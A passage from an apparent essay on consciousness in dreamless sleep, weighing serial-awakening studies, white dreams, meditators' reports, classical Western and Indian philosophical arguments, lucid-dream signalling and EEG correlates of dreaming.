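| REM | 515 | 81% | 2% | 17% |

People woken at sleep onset described an experience even more often than people woken from REM. After 31 of the 64 awakenings from N3, people described some specific content. So "dreamless sleep" is the wrong name for N3 about half the time, at least if "dream" has the broad meaning that Wong and colleagues give it.

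But the N3 figure comes from only 64 awakenings. Even if each had come from a different person, the true rate of no experience in N3 could, by chance alone, be anywhere between about 29 and 53 per cent. The database also mixes overnight studies with daytime naps, and free descriptions with structured interviews. Wong and colleagues allowed for differences between studies and between people, and still found that reports of experience became rarer as non-REM sleep deepened. Time of night may explain some of this trend, since people recall more dreams in the second half of the night, after most of their N3 is over.

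The figures for white dreams are the least reliable. Some studies offered volunteers only two answers, recall or no recall, so "no recall" could mean either a white dream or nothing at all. Where a study had kept the volunteers' own words, its researchers could separate the two. Otherwise, Wong and colleagues left the answer in a combined category.

### A further question for people who report nothing

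The largest of these studies of N2 is *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, which Adriana Michalak and her colleagues published in March 2026. They pooled two experiments in which 44 healthy adults, averaging 26 years old, slept in the laboratory for 196 nights in total. They woke people only from N2, because it occurs throughout the night and reports from it vary widely, and because they didn't want to interrupt N3 or REM.

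Each alarm came at least 15 minutes after the volunteer fell asleep and after at least five minutes of stable N2 sleep. The researchers avoided waking anyone within ten minutes of the end of a REM period, in case the volunteer described a leftover REM dream. They told volunteers to describe only their final experience before the alarm, and aimed for 8 to 12 awakenings a night. Before the study, they read every volunteer a manual that explained the definitions and questions, and had them practise the questionnaire at home each morning for a week.

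In 432 of the 1,024 awakenings from EEG-confirmed N2 sleep, volunteers reported an experience. In 364 they reported having had an experience but could not recall what it was, and in 228 they reported no experience. Most earlier studies would have counted those 228 as unconscious. Michalak and colleagues instead asked whether the volunteer had had a sense of presence just before waking, which they defined as a feeling of being alive, or of perceiving the present moment or the passage of time. They counted a volunteer who said no as having been unconscious. On average, volunteers chose each answer half the time.

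The 228 reports are 22.3 per cent of all 1,024 awakenings. One extra question halved this apparent unconsciousness, to about 11 per cent. That figure is approximate because the researchers averaged each volunteer's percentage instead of publishing a count. Volunteers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so some nearly always chose a sense of presence and others hardly ever did.

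A stricter researcher could count someone as conscious only if she can describe what she experienced. Under that criterion, 58 per cent of the same awakenings count as unconscious. Someone who sleeps for eight hours spends about four of them in N2. If the awakenings were a fair sample of that time, she would be unconscious for 2 hours 19 minutes of it on the strict criterion, 53 minutes on the usual one, and 27 minutes if a sense of presence counts as consciousness, even though her brain and her reports are the same in all three calculations.

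The volunteers also rated how deeply they had slept and how sleepy they felt, and these ratings differed with their answers to the extra question. They rated their sleep as shallowest when they reported a sense of presence. When they chose unconsciousness, they rated their sleep about as deep as when they had been dreaming, and they felt sleepier on waking than after any kind of experience. Sleepy people guessing at random between the two options would also have split about evenly, but their guesses would not have produced this pattern.

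The reported sense of presence may not have been real. A volunteer who woke feeling that she had slept lightly might have inferred that she had been dimly aware. Hearing the alarm would also have made her aware of the present moment, and she may find it hard to tell whether that awareness began before the alarm.

The manual had introduced the volunteers to all the questions, yet when first asked what had been going through their minds, they said nothing had. A bare sense of existing may not seem like something that "goes through your mind", so people may leave it out until somebody asks about it. Or being asked directly may have led them to report it. Researchers could test this by giving half the volunteers a manual that never mentions a sense of presence and comparing how the two groups describe their blank awakenings in their own words.

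### Why laboratories disagree about N2

Michalak and colleagues first classed 22 per cent of N2 awakenings as no experience, far below the 58 per cent that Darracq and colleagues give for the 2013 study. The 2013 study had only seven volunteers, but chance is unlikely to explain the 36-point gap. In the 2026 study, the share of no-experience reports varied between volunteers with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so the average for seven similar people would probably fall within about 14 points of the 2026 figure.

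The studies' procedures differed in ways that could have affected the reports. The 2013 team woke people at short intervals all night, in every stage, which may have left them too tired to remember much. The 2026 volunteers also had a week's practice beforehand in attending to their experiences on waking. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

In *Tononi Serial Awakenings*, a later and more informative dataset from the same laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Siclari, Baird and colleagues list 261 awakenings of 36 people from N2. People reported an experience after 42 per cent of these awakenings, no experience after 39 per cent, and an experience they could not recall after the remaining 19 per cent. Michalak and colleagues also found that volunteers woken from N2 could describe an experience 42 per cent of the time. Of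 the other 58 per cent of awakenings, about two thirds produced reports of no experience in Wisconsin, while more than 60 per cent produced reports of a forgotten experience in Michalak's 2026 study.

The difference seems to be in where people draw the line between a vague impression and no impression. Training could easily move that line, because someone who has just learned about white dreams may be quicker to report one. Windt and colleagues wrote in 2016 that awakenings from N2 and N3 produced dreams, white dreams and reports of nothing in roughly equal numbers, which puts the line somewhere in between.

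The 58 per cent from 2013 may include white dreams, since awakenings without a describable experience add up to 58 per cent in both of the later datasets. But Darracq and colleagues present it as the share of awakenings after which people reported unconsciousness, and the match may be a coincidence. Even if their figure of 77 per cent for deep sleep (N3) also includes white dreams, it is still higher than the comparable 52 per cent in the database of Wong and colleagues.

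### Experiences that aren't dreams

Windt and colleagues, who reserve "dream" for being present in a hallucinated world, divide all other experiences during sleep into three groups.

One group of reports consists of thoughts and images without a surrounding scene. A sleeper might see a motionless face, hear a few notes of music, feel herself falling, or go over what she has to say at a meeting. These experiences are common at sleep onset and in non-REM sleep, and they usually lack a plot. Windt and colleagues add that even the immersive dreams people report from N2 or N3 are often static scenes that seem to have lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

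Another group consists of perceptions and bodily sensations that come mainly from outside the brain. Sleepers sometimes work the sound of an alarm clock into a dream, but the brain still generates most of that dream. If a sleeper hears the alarm or feels a sore arm with no dream around it, Windt and colleagues call the experience dreamless. They admit that some cases are indeterminate, such as a real pain in an imaginary setting.

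Sleepwalking shows why it is useful to distinguish dreams from dreamless experience. One patient stood up in bed during N3 and raised his arm, and later said he had been trying to hold up a collapsing roof. Windt and colleagues count this as a dream because he experienced a world that didn't exist. A sleepwalker who drives a car may instead be perceiving the actual road, which would make his experience dreamless. These reports make it implausible that sleepwalkers never have experiences, although Windt and colleagues allow that some episodes may involve none.

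The remaining group is the most controversial. It would consist of experiences with no images, thoughts or sensations. Windt and colleagues mention two things that might be left: a sense of the present moment, perhaps with some sense of duration, or a bare feeling of being alive. Michalak and colleagues defined a sense of presence as one "and/or" the other, so when a volunteer answers "yes", we can't tell which she meant.

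Serial awakening should easily detect thoughts, images and sensations, provided researchers don't ask only about dreams. Contentless experiences are much easier to miss, because a person who had one has nothing to describe. They might say that they experienced nothing, or that they experienced something but can't remember what. Windt and colleagues conjecture that some reports of white dreams accurately describe a state with very little in it, and that nothing has been forgotten. In the 2026 study, about 70 per cent of white dreams came without any impression of having forgotten something rich and detailed. This fits their conjecture, but it fits equally well with the suggestion by Michalak and colleagues that the brain often fails to store unremarkable experiences.

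Some people with insomnia underestimate how long they have slept, and when researchers wake them from N2 or REM sleep, they are more likely than good sleepers to say they were already awake. Windt and colleagues suggest that they may have thoughts, sensations or perhaps a bare awareness during sleep, and take this as proof that they weren't asleep.

Windt and colleagues consider it an open question whether experience continues all night or sleep also includes periods of unconsciousness.

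### Awareness without content

Some experienced meditators say they have remained aware in deep sleep without being aware of anything in particular, much as the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools held. They often call it "witnessing" sleep. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, interviewed people at length to find out what such an experience is like.

The researchers began with an online survey about unusual sleep experiences, which 573 people answered. They shortlisted 38 who described a well-remembered recent episode of awareness without an object, interviewed 18 of them, and analysed the reports of 12. The interviews averaged about an hour and a half. The interviewers tried to return each person to one particular episode and draw out details without suggesting any, and they steered people away from theories about what the episode meant.

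All 12 people described a phase of "nothingness". Four reached it from a lucid dream when the scenery disappeared, in one case after the dreamer jumped in the air and in another after an explosion. Five reached it by staying aware as they fell asleep, when their thoughts or bodily feelings stopped. The other three found themselves aware and couldn't say what had come before. Most reported having no body or hardly any sense of one, yet most felt that they were somewhere.

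On closer questioning, few of these experiences were empty. One participant was aware of tiny movements, another of being bathed in light, and another of a tapping inside the chest. Others noticed the darkness, or that they couldn't feel their limbs, which is still an awareness of something. Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the interviews revealed some contents in states that people had first described as awareness of nothing. The interviews are therefore better evidence for experiences with very little content than for experiences with none.

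These reports are also weak evidence about sleep. Nobody recorded the participants' brain activity, and Alcaraz-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which stage of sleep people were in, or whether they were asleep at all. This is especially a problem for the five who had just been lying in bed trying to relax. Most participants already knew about the kind of experience being studied, which some traditions treat as a high spiritual achievement, and one realised during the experience that it would be good to discuss in the coming interview. The researchers also chose people because they had reported such episodes, so 12 out of 573 isn't an estimate of how common such episodes are.

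Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, had a far larger sample but a similar selection problem. They invited committed meditators to take an online survey about "pure awareness", asked them to pass on the link, and then advertised the survey to relevant groups on social media. Of the 2,466 people who answered an opening question, 2,257 said they had had such an experience, but few people in the general population would know what the question meant.

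Those who said yes picked one particular experience and answered 92 questions about it by moving a slider between 0 and 100. One question asked whether it had occurred during dreamless deep sleep, and another whether it had occurred during the dream state. Gamma and Metzinger then used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, on 1,403 largely complete responses. The two sleep questions and one about ordinary waking formed a separate group, in which the answers about waking moved in the opposite direction to those about sleep.

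Gamma and Metzinger think this group of questions concerns pure awareness in non-REM sleep, though they say the result needs replicating. The statistics offer little support for that reading. The two sets of answers were positively correlated, which is strange if the questions are taken literally, because one experience can't easily have occurred both in a dream and in dreamless sleep. Perhaps many respondents were only distinguishing sleep from waking. The group also had the lowest internal consistency of the 12 they found, at 0.52, where 1 is perfect. And people answering from memory at home couldn't have known whether they had been in N3, in REM or merely drowsy.

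The 2026 awakenings are better evidence in several ways. The volunteers were healthy sleepers recruited through advertisements or word of mouth, rather than people who had come forward to describe awareness without content. EEG showed that they had been asleep, and they answered straight after the alarm instead of days or weeks later. But they were still counted as having had a sense of presence only after the questioner had named it. All of the awakenings were from N2, so they don't show how people woken from N3 would answer the same question.

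## Does remembering nothing show that there was no experience?

Suppose researchers wake a woman from N3 and she says that nothing was going through her mind, not even a sense of existing. She may have had no experience before the alarm, or she may have had one and kept no memory of it, even for the few seconds it took them to ask. She would give the same answer in both cases. The strength of her answer as evidence that she had no experience depends on how often sleepers completely forget an experience, which we can call the forgetting rate.

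Suppose that, before a woken sleeper answers, researchers think there is a 50 per cent chance that she was having an experience, and that people who experienced nothing always report nothing. If sleepers completely forget one experience in ten, her saying that she remembers nothing lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. If they forget nine in ten, it lowers the chance only to about 47 per cent, and if they forget every experience, the chance stays at 50 per cent. In general, if p is the chance beforehand and f is the forgetting rate, the chance afterwards is pf / (pf + 1 − p).

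The forgetting rate also affects what the overall figures mean. In Wong and colleagues' database, people reported no experience after 41 per cent of awakenings from N3. If sleepers never forget an experience, they had been experiencing something before the other 59 per cent. But if they forget 41 per cent of their experiences, their answers would be the same even if they had been experiencing something before every awakening. So, provided the memories are genuine, the reports give a minimum for how often deep sleepers have experiences, but no maximum.

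### Does the mind always think?

René Descartes believed that the mind never stops thinking, because it is a thinking substance and thought belongs to it as size and shape belong to a body. He counted sensing, imagining and feeling as thinking, but only when the person is conscious of doing them, as Lancaster University's *For Descartes, our thoughts are limited to states of which we are conscious* explains. On his view the mind is therefore always conscious, so he must hold that people very often forget what they experience in deep sleep.

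Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, argued about this with Descartes in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (1641). Gassendi remarked that Descartes's view that the mind always thinks would hardly convince people who couldn't see how anyone thinks in deep sleep or in the womb. Descartes answered that even healthy, wide-awake adults forget many thoughts they know they had. He added that while the mind is joined to a body, it can remember a thought only through traces in the brain, and the brain of an infant or a sound sleeper is in no state to receive them.

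This is a reasonable account of how a sleeper could have experiences and forget them all. But Descartes based his claim that sleepers do have them on his theory of the mind, not on anything he had observed about sleep.

Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that whether he had been thinking all the previous night is a question of fact, which nobody can settle by assuming that souls always think. By the same method, one could assume that all watches think while they are ticking, and conclude that his watch had been thinking all night.

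Locke conflates two kinds of thought that a sleeper can't report. The first is a thought that the sleeper isn't conscious of even at the time. Locke finds this unintelligible, like saying that a man is always hungry but doesn't always feel it. Descartes could agree, since he didn't believe in unconscious thoughts either. The second is a thought that the sleeper is conscious of and then forgets. Locke admits that the soul may always think without always remembering, but he says it is much more probable that it sometimes doesn't think.

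One of Locke's arguments is that thoughts forgotten at once would be useless. The soul would be like a mirror, which receives images and keeps none of them. He says a wise Creator would not have let so admirable a faculty be wasted for at least a quarter of its time. This argument is weak even for someone who believes in a Creator. A pain that a person forgets at once was still a pain, and experience during sleep might be a by-product of something useful, such as the brain monitoring sounds for danger.

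Locke also mentions a scholar with a good memory who said he had never dreamed until he had a fever at about 25. But people woken from REM sleep usually have a dream to describe, so it is much more likely that he had dreamed before then and forgotten it all by morning.

Locke's best argument is a proposed test, in which a man is woken from a sound sleep and asked what he was thinking at that moment. If the man can find nothing, Locke says, anyone who assures him that he was thinking "must be a notable diviner of thoughts". Sleep laboratories now do this routinely, and the results favour Locke less than he expected. People have something specific to describe in about half of awakenings from N3, though in the rest they don't, as Locke predicted.

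In the eighteenth century, the hymn-writer Isaac Watts replied to Locke that we may be conscious of a thought in sleep one moment and forget it the next, so forgetting a dream, however quickly, doesn't prove that we didn't have it. That is true, but Locke claimed only that such forgetting was improbable.

Drinking can make people forget hours of experience. A man may talk and laugh all evening and remember none of it the next day. But if a friend asks him during the evening what he was just talking about, he can usually answer, so he would pass Locke's test. If a sleeper who fails the test was having an experience, he must have forgotten it in the seconds between the alarm and the question, or his brain must never have stored it.

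### Leibniz's tiny perceptions

In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke finished in about 1704, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz agrees with Descartes that the soul always thinks. He says that at every moment we have countless perceptions we don't notice, because they are too small and numerous or too unvarying to stand out. People who live beside a mill stop noticing its noise, although it still affects their ears. He also argues that someone who hears the roar of the sea must have some perception of each small wave, because a hundred thousand nothings can't add up to something.

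He applies the same reasoning to sleep. He argues that the loudest noise in the world could never wake us if we did not perceive its quiet beginning. On this view, someone who is easy to wake must already have some faint sense of what is going on around him.

Each wave must contribute something to what reaches the ear, and a sound must affect a sleeper's brain before it can wake him, but this doesn't show that each contribution produces a small perception. A light push on a doorbell may produce no ring at all, even though a firmer push rings it. Leibniz would reject the comparison, since he held that nature never makes leaps and that noticeable perceptions must grow gradually out of unnoticeable ones. But someone could accept that processes in the brain grow gradually and still think that experience begins only when they reach a certain strength.

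Leibniz's tiny perceptions may not be experiences. He calls them sensations, but he also says that we aren't aware of them, and he grants that a soul with nothing else would feel neither pleasure nor pain. They may be more like the perceptions of DB, the patient who correctly guessed letters he said he couldn't see. If so, Leibniz has given a reason to think that sleepers' minds remain active, but Locke could accept that without accepting that sleepers experience anything.

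One of Leibniz's examples does bear on forgetting. A person may hear a noise without paying attention to it, and not realise she heard it until somebody mentions it immediately afterwards. If nobody had mentioned it, she would have said she heard nothing. The N2 sleepers who first reported nothing, then reported a sense of presence when researchers asked about one, may be in the same position. In *New Essays Concerning Human Understanding* (1896 translation), he suggests that people could remember many forgotten things "if they were recalled as they should be". If so, some sleepers may answer "nothing" because the question was a poor one.

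### "I slept peacefully"

Descartes, Locke and Leibniz were all trying to explain why people have no memory of deep sleep. The Indian philosophers of the Yoga and Advaita Vedānta schools denied that there was nothing to remember. They pointed out that people wake from dreamless sleep and say something like "I slept peacefully and I did not know anything", and they took this to be a report from memory. The earliest version of the argument that Thompson knows of is in a commentary by Vyāsa from the third or fourth century. It has three premises:

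1. On waking from dreamless sleep, a person knows that she slept peacefully and knew nothing.
2. She knows this by remembering it, not by working it out.
3. A person can remember only what she has experienced.

So she must have experienced the peace and the not-knowing while she was asleep. In this argument, "not knowing" is itself a sort of experience, that of a mind with no object before it.

The philosophers of the Nyāya school accepted that people make such reports but rejected the second premise. They thought that a person who wakes feeling well infers that she slept peacefully. Nyāya logicians set out an inference in five steps, and their standard example concerns a fire. There is fire on the hill, because there is smoke there; wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen; so there is fire on the hill. Thompson reconstructs the corresponding inference about sleep from the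 way the school's Advaita opponents understood it:

1. While I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.
2. This is because I was in a special state, not awake, or because my senses and mental faculties had shut down.
3. Whenever I am in such a state, or my faculties have shut down, I know nothing.
4. This is what happens when someone faints or takes a blow to the head.
5. So while I was in dreamless sleep, I knew nothing.

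Nobody goes through these steps consciously on waking. Nyāya philosophers claimed that the reasoning is implicit, and that spelling it out shows it is sound.

The Advaitins replied that the sleeper cannot establish the second step. If she says that she was in a special state because she knew nothing, she is arguing in a circle. If she infers that her senses shut down because they now feel refreshed, she needs a reason to connect the two. She could have observed the connection only by knowing that her senses were inactive, which a sleeper doesn't know. If she appeals to a further inference, that inference raises the same problem, and so on without end. The Advaitins concluded that she must simply remember.

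This is less decisive than it looks, because she can learn about sleep from other people. She has seen her brother lie still through a loud conversation and wake up refreshed, unable to repeat a word of it. She can reasonably infer that the same happens to her. But that shows only that she was unaware of the room, since her brother may have been dreaming throughout. The Advaitins also had a good reply here, which was that being unable to remember anything doesn't prove that one wasn't conscious.

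Each school therefore has a good objection to the other. The Nyāya inference can't establish that a sleeper had no experience, but its failure doesn't show that she remembers having one. She might wrongly assume that she knows what her sleep was like. Thompson himself notes that people can wake refreshed after a physically restless night, or tired after a deep and undisturbed one, so a feeling of having slept peacefully isn't always accurate.

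The question mattered to both schools because of their views of the self. In Advaita Vedānta the self is pure consciousness, so if consciousness stopped every night, so would the self. The Nyāya school held that consciousness is a quality the self has only when it is aware of some object, and that the self can exist without it for a while. The Advaitins also had to explain how anyone could remember "I knew nothing", since they believed that the sense of being an "I" shuts down in deep sleep. They answered that an impression of not-knowing lingers until the person wakes, when the sense of "I" returns and the person takes the impression as their own. On this account the waking mind adds something to the memory, and critics of the argument suspect that it supplies all of it.

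### Can researchers trust a report of nothing?

Thompson defends the Indian argument without relying on the claim that the self is pure consciousness. He says the argument needs only the possibility that some waking impressions of sleep are genuine episodic memories, which are memories of events one lived through. The impressions don't have to be accurate in general. A person can have an episodic memory of an event only if they experienced it at the time, so if a genuine episodic memory of dreamless sleep is possible, experience during dreamless sleep is possible too.

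Thompson considers the objection that apparent memories can come from other sources. Adults sometimes seem to remember childhood events that they know about only from family photographs. Similarly, a sleeper's brain might gather information about her body and surroundings without any experience, and she might wake with the impression that something had been going on. Thompson again answers that not every apparent memory has to be genuine. He also accepts that a genuine memory wouldn't show that she was conscious all night, because she might remember a few conscious stretches as if they had been continuous.

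This answers someone who thinks that experience in dreamless sleep is a contradiction in terms. It won't persuade anyone who thinks that such experience is possible but never happens. Someone who doubts that deep sleepers can have experiences will equally doubt that anyone could have a genuine episodic memory of one.

In *Just in Time*, a commentary on Thompson's paper, Windt (2015) agrees with him but sets out three objections his opponents could raise. The first is that accurate reports are no use to researchers who can't tell them from inaccurate ones. The second is that, to find out how often dreamless sleepers have experiences, researchers must also be able to trust people who say they had none. The third is that if only expert meditators can give reliable reports, they are too unusual a group to justify changing the general view of sleep.

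She answers the first two by pointing out that dream researchers already face the same problems. They assume that reports are trustworthy when people give them in good conditions, such as immediately after waking in the laboratory. She calls this the transparency assumption. They also assume that anyone who had been dreaming would be able to say so in those conditions, which she calls the reportability assumption. A researcher who says that dreams are more common in REM than in N3 needs both assumptions. Windt argues that it would be arbitrary to believe a volunteer who describes a train journey but not one who says "nothing" in the same conditions, unless there was an independent reason to think the second had forgotten. Researchers who accept both reports have no good reason to dismiss a volunteer who reports an experience without content.

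How researchers ask about dreams can greatly change what people report. Emotions seemed fairly rare in people's free descriptions of their dreams, but when researchers asked dreamers to go through their reports line by line and note any emotion, the number of emotions rose tenfold, and 95 per cent of the reports contained some. Dreamers had evidently been leaving out emotions because nobody had asked about them.

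Windt suggests answering the objection about meditators by studying white dreams and insomnia in which people mistake sleep for waking, since both occur in people with no special training. Thompson accepts both suggestions in *The neurophenomenology of sleep states*, which is part of his reply to her.

Researchers who assume that sleepers can report their dreams also assume that sleepers rarely forget them. Windt is right that researchers usually don't defend the second assumption, but it doesn't follow that a report of nothing deserves as much trust as a report of a dream. Windt argues that dream reports are probably genuine memories because memory explains them better than invention does. That argument doesn't extend to reports of nothing, which forgetting and the absence of experience explain equally well. People are often groggy when they wake from N3, which gives researchers some independent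 reason to suspect forgetting.

### Could dreams be false memories?

All these arguments assume that when people remember a dream, they had an experience while they were asleep. Norman Malcolm denied this. He held that if a person is in any state of consciousness, it follows logically that he isn't sound asleep. A man who climbs a mountain in a dream hasn't climbed one while asleep, and Malcolm thought that a man who feels afraid in a dream hasn't felt afraid while asleep either. We can tell that someone has dreamt, Malcolm wrote, because "upon awaking he tells a dream". On his view, a sleeper who wakes and tells a long dream was just as unconscious as one who wakes and remembers nothing.

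Windt compares this to the Nyāya inference and finds the same fault in it. A dreamer who wakes up in bed can infer that he didn't climb a mountain, but he can't infer that he didn't feel afraid unless he already knows that sleepers have no feelings, which is the point at issue. *Malcolm on dreaming*, a 1971 thesis from the University of British Columbia, argues similarly that a sound sleeper's failure to show any experience doesn't prove that he has none, any more than it does for a stoic. Malcolm also doesn't explain why people would wake up with vivid impressions of experiences they never had.

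According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, Daniel Dennett suggested in 1976 that the sleeping brain might put a dream together out of old memories without any experience, as a machine can record a television programme overnight for its owner to watch in the morning. Or the brain might put the dream together at the moment of waking. In either case, the person would seem to remember an experience that she was having for the first time.

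Dennett's main evidence was that some dreams seem to anticipate what wakes the dreamer. He dreamed of a long search for a neighbour's goat, which finally began to bleat just as his alarm clock went off. The nineteenth-century French scholar Alfred Maury dreamed that he lived through the French Revolution and was about to be guillotined, then woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. If these dreams took place in order before the dreamers woke, their plots were leading up to events that the dreamers couldn't have foreseen. Dennett argued that a story chosen by the brain on waking would explain the match better.

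Such stories are weak evidence. Alarm clocks go off every morning, and people remember the few mornings when the dream happened to fit. Dennett may also have heard the alarm as a goat for a second or two while still asleep, and acquired a false memory of searching for it. That would mean dream memories can be wrong about what came before the alarm, but not that he was unconscious until he woke.

### What lucid dreamers can show

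Lucid dreamers provide much better evidence, because they can communicate while asleep. Dennett had suggested that a lucid dream might be only a remembered story in which the dreamer knows that he is dreaming. The sleep researcher Stephen LaBerge asked lucid dreamers to make agreed eye movements, such as left-right-left-right, when they realised that they were dreaming. One man signalled that he was lucid, flew around for a while, and then signalled that he had woken up, though he was still dreaming. When he realised this, he signalled that he was lucid again, but moved his eyes too many times and corrected himself. He signalled once more when he actually woke up. The report he gave before seeing the recording matched it.

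Someone who agreed with Dennett could say that the man's brain had stored the instruction and carried it out unconsciously. That might explain a single signal, but it is much harder to believe when the man notices a mistake and corrects it. In another of LaBerge's experiments, dreamers signalled, counted to ten in the dream and signalled again. They also signalled before and after estimating ten seconds without counting. LaBerge concluded that things take about as long in dreams as in waking life.

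Lucid dreams often start as ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt that only lucid dreamers are conscious. In one report, a man is crawling along a pavement in San Francisco and wonders why he can't walk. He becomes curious, then frightened, and finally remembers that he always walks upright there and realises that he must be dreaming. It would be strange if he had become conscious only with that last thought, since his puzzlement and fear had led him to it.

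The signals therefore show that people can have experiences during sleep and remember them accurately afterwards. They show very little about deep sleep, because to send a signal, a dreamer has to remember an instruction from the evening before and deliberately move his eyes. A sleeper in N3 might have a faint sense of existing without being able to do either, so the lack of signals from N3 doesn't show that he is unconscious. A sleeper also can't signal that he is having no experience.

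Researchers could use lucid dreamers to measure forgetting. They could wake some immediately after the dreamers signal that they know they are dreaming, wake others five or ten minutes after the signal, and count how many in each group remember signalling. This would give a forgetting rate for experiences known to have happened. The rate would probably underestimate forgetting in N3 sleep, since realising that one is dreaming is more memorable than a bare sense of being alive.

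### How to tell forgetting from absence

If sleepers have experiences and quickly forget them, more people should report nothing the longer researchers wait before asking. Some who could have described a dream at once should remember a minute later only that they had one. If they had no experience, waiting should make no difference. Suppose 40 per cent of people woken from N3 said "nothing" when questioned immediately, 50 per cent after one minute and 58 per cent after two. Researchers could project the curve back to the moment of waking to estimate how many experiences were lost before the first question. But some people would probably still report nothing, either because they had experienced nothing or because their brains had never stored the experience.

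Comparing stages of sleep is less helpful. More people report nothing as sleep deepens from N1 to N3, but we would expect that whether experience becomes rarer or the brain becomes worse at storing it.

White dreams are more informative. If memory gets worse as non-REM sleep deepens, then among people who say they were experiencing something, the proportion who can't say what should rise. In the database of Wong and colleagues, it rises from about one in ninety after N1 to one in eight after N2 and nearly one in five after N3, compared with one in forty after REM. This is suggestive at best, because the N3 figure rests on only about seven white dreams. Interpreting the trend as worsening memory also assumes that white dreams are forgotten experiences. If many of them are accurate reports of experiences with very little content, as Windt and colleagues suggest, the trend could mean that experience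 becomes simpler in deeper sleep.

Even so, white dreams make complete forgetting more plausible. If people can forget the content of an experience so quickly, they might also forget having had it, and would then say that there had been nothing. Locke thought it very unlikely that memory would fail so consistently, but a single cause could produce all the failures, just as one power cut can stop a security camera from recording all night.

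If forgetting explains most reports of nothing, people should mostly forget dull experiences, and they should be more likely to remember a frightening dream than a vague thought about breakfast. Specific questions should help them recall some of the dull experiences, as they helped people recall emotions in dreams. But researchers can't check whether the experiences that nobody remembers were dull.

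They could try to get round this by supplying the content themselves, for example by playing a sound to someone in N3, waking him, and asking which of two sounds he had heard. But if he guessed correctly, his brain might have stored the sound without his having experienced it, as in Thompson's objection about information gathered during sleep. If he guessed wrongly, he might still have had an experience unrelated to the sound, since sleepers' experiences are mostly cut off from their surroundings.

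Researchers can therefore detect experiences that fade after waking by asking sooner, and experiences that people overlook by asking better questions. If they did both and the number of people reporting nothing hardly changed, that would make it more likely that those people had experienced nothing. But neither method could detect an experience that the brain never stored.

A measure of brain activity might show whether a sleeper who remembers nothing had an experience, if it reliably distinguished experience from its absence where people's reports are trustworthy. Windt thinks that using such a measure to check reports would be circular, because researchers can find it only by relying on reports. This seems too strong, since physicists came to trust thermometers over the sense of hot and cold that had first guided them. But anyone who applied the measure to a person who reports nothing after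 waking from N3 would have to assume that an experience looks the same in the brain whether or not the person can remember it.

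## Can brain recordings show whether a sleeper is conscious?

The simplest way to look for a brain measure of experience is to compare people who are awake with people in N3. But waking people also have more noradrenaline in the cortex, keep track of the room and are ready to do what the experimenter asks. A measure that separates the two groups could reflect any of these differences rather than experience.

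Comparing waking brains with sleeping brains is a poor way to find the activity that consciousness depends on. People are conscious more often when awake, but their brains also differ from sleeping brains in other ways. A better comparison is between sleep with conscious experience and sleep without it. Serial awakening, in which researchers repeatedly wake sleepers and ask what they were just experiencing, allows this comparison within a single sleep stage.

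Some differences remain even then. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, Nieminen and colleagues concede that non-REM sleep varies from moment to moment, so it is never truly uniform. A person sleeping lightly for N2 may be more likely to have an experience, but also more likely to remember it.

### The back of the cortex

*The neural correlates of dreaming* (Siclari, Baird and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known comparison within sleep stages. The researchers recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes, woke them repeatedly, and compared the last 20 seconds of EEG before reports of experience with the last 20 seconds before reports of none. One experiment had 32 people and 233 awakenings, and another had seven trained people and 815 awakenings.

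Siclari and colleagues found that sleepers had less slow activity (1 to 4 Hz) in a region at the back of the cortex, on both sides of the brain, before reporting an experience than before reporting none. They call this region the "posterior hot zone". The rest of the cortex could be full of slow waves at the time. The researchers found a similar difference in REM sleep, though that comparison included only ten people.

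This result could explain why people dream in different stages of sleep. Siclari and colleagues think that experience stops when slow waves fill the hot zone, whatever the rest of the cortex is doing. The hot zone includes the visual areas and others that help create a sense of place, so it is a plausible source of dreams.

The activity also seemed to match what people said they had dreamed. When the seven trained volunteers reported dreaming of faces, fast activity had been higher in an area that responds to faces in waking life. When they reported speech, it had been higher in an area for understanding speech. The statistical tests were lenient, and the effects were weak. If the effects are real, the brain doesn't invent the whole dream at the moment of waking, which Dennett had suggested was possible. They don't rule out his other suggestion, that the sleeping brain composes dreams without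 any experience, because the brain could represent faces unconsciously.

### Experience or memory?

Ruby (2020) objects in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* that the no-experience group probably contains an unknown number of people who dreamed and forgot. In her view, Siclari and colleagues found at best a sign that a person will recall a dream. She points out that one part of the hot zone, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is more active in people who often recall dreams, even when they are awake. Damage there can end dream reports.

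In a white dream, people remember dreaming but can't say what they dreamt. The hot zone also showed less slow activity before reports of white dreams than before reports of no experience, and Siclari and colleagues found no significant difference in slow activity between white dreams and dreams that people could describe. Dreams that people could describe came with more fast activity further forward in the brain. So low slow activity in the hot zone doesn't seem to depend on remembering the details.

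But people with white dreams remember that there was an experience. Ruby worries about people who forget even that, whom Siclari and colleagues would have counted as having had no experience. If the hot zone tracks experience, counting these people that way would have made the measured difference between the two groups smaller than the true one. If it tracks whether the brain is storing anything at all, the same recordings would show a difference in memory. The comparison doesn't favour either reading.

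Researchers also disagree about how much the hot zone explains. In The Scientist's *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming*, Lampros Perogamvros, who worked on the study, said that a restricted region at the back of the brain supports consciousness, not a broad network that includes the frontal lobes. The sleep researcher Robert Stickgold thought this went too far, and compared it to saying that people sign their names with a thumb and index finger, leaving out the brain.

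### Predicting reports

In a third experiment, Siclari and colleagues tried to predict, before waking people, whether they would report an experience. Seven new volunteers slept undisturbed for one night while a computer measured slow and fast activity over the hot zone in each minute of non-REM sleep. On the next two nights, the computer woke a volunteer only when it could make a prediction. It predicted an experience when slow activity was in the lowest 15 per cent for that person and fast activity was in the highest 15 per cent. It predicted no experience when slow activity was in the highest 15 per cent and fast activity was in the lowest.

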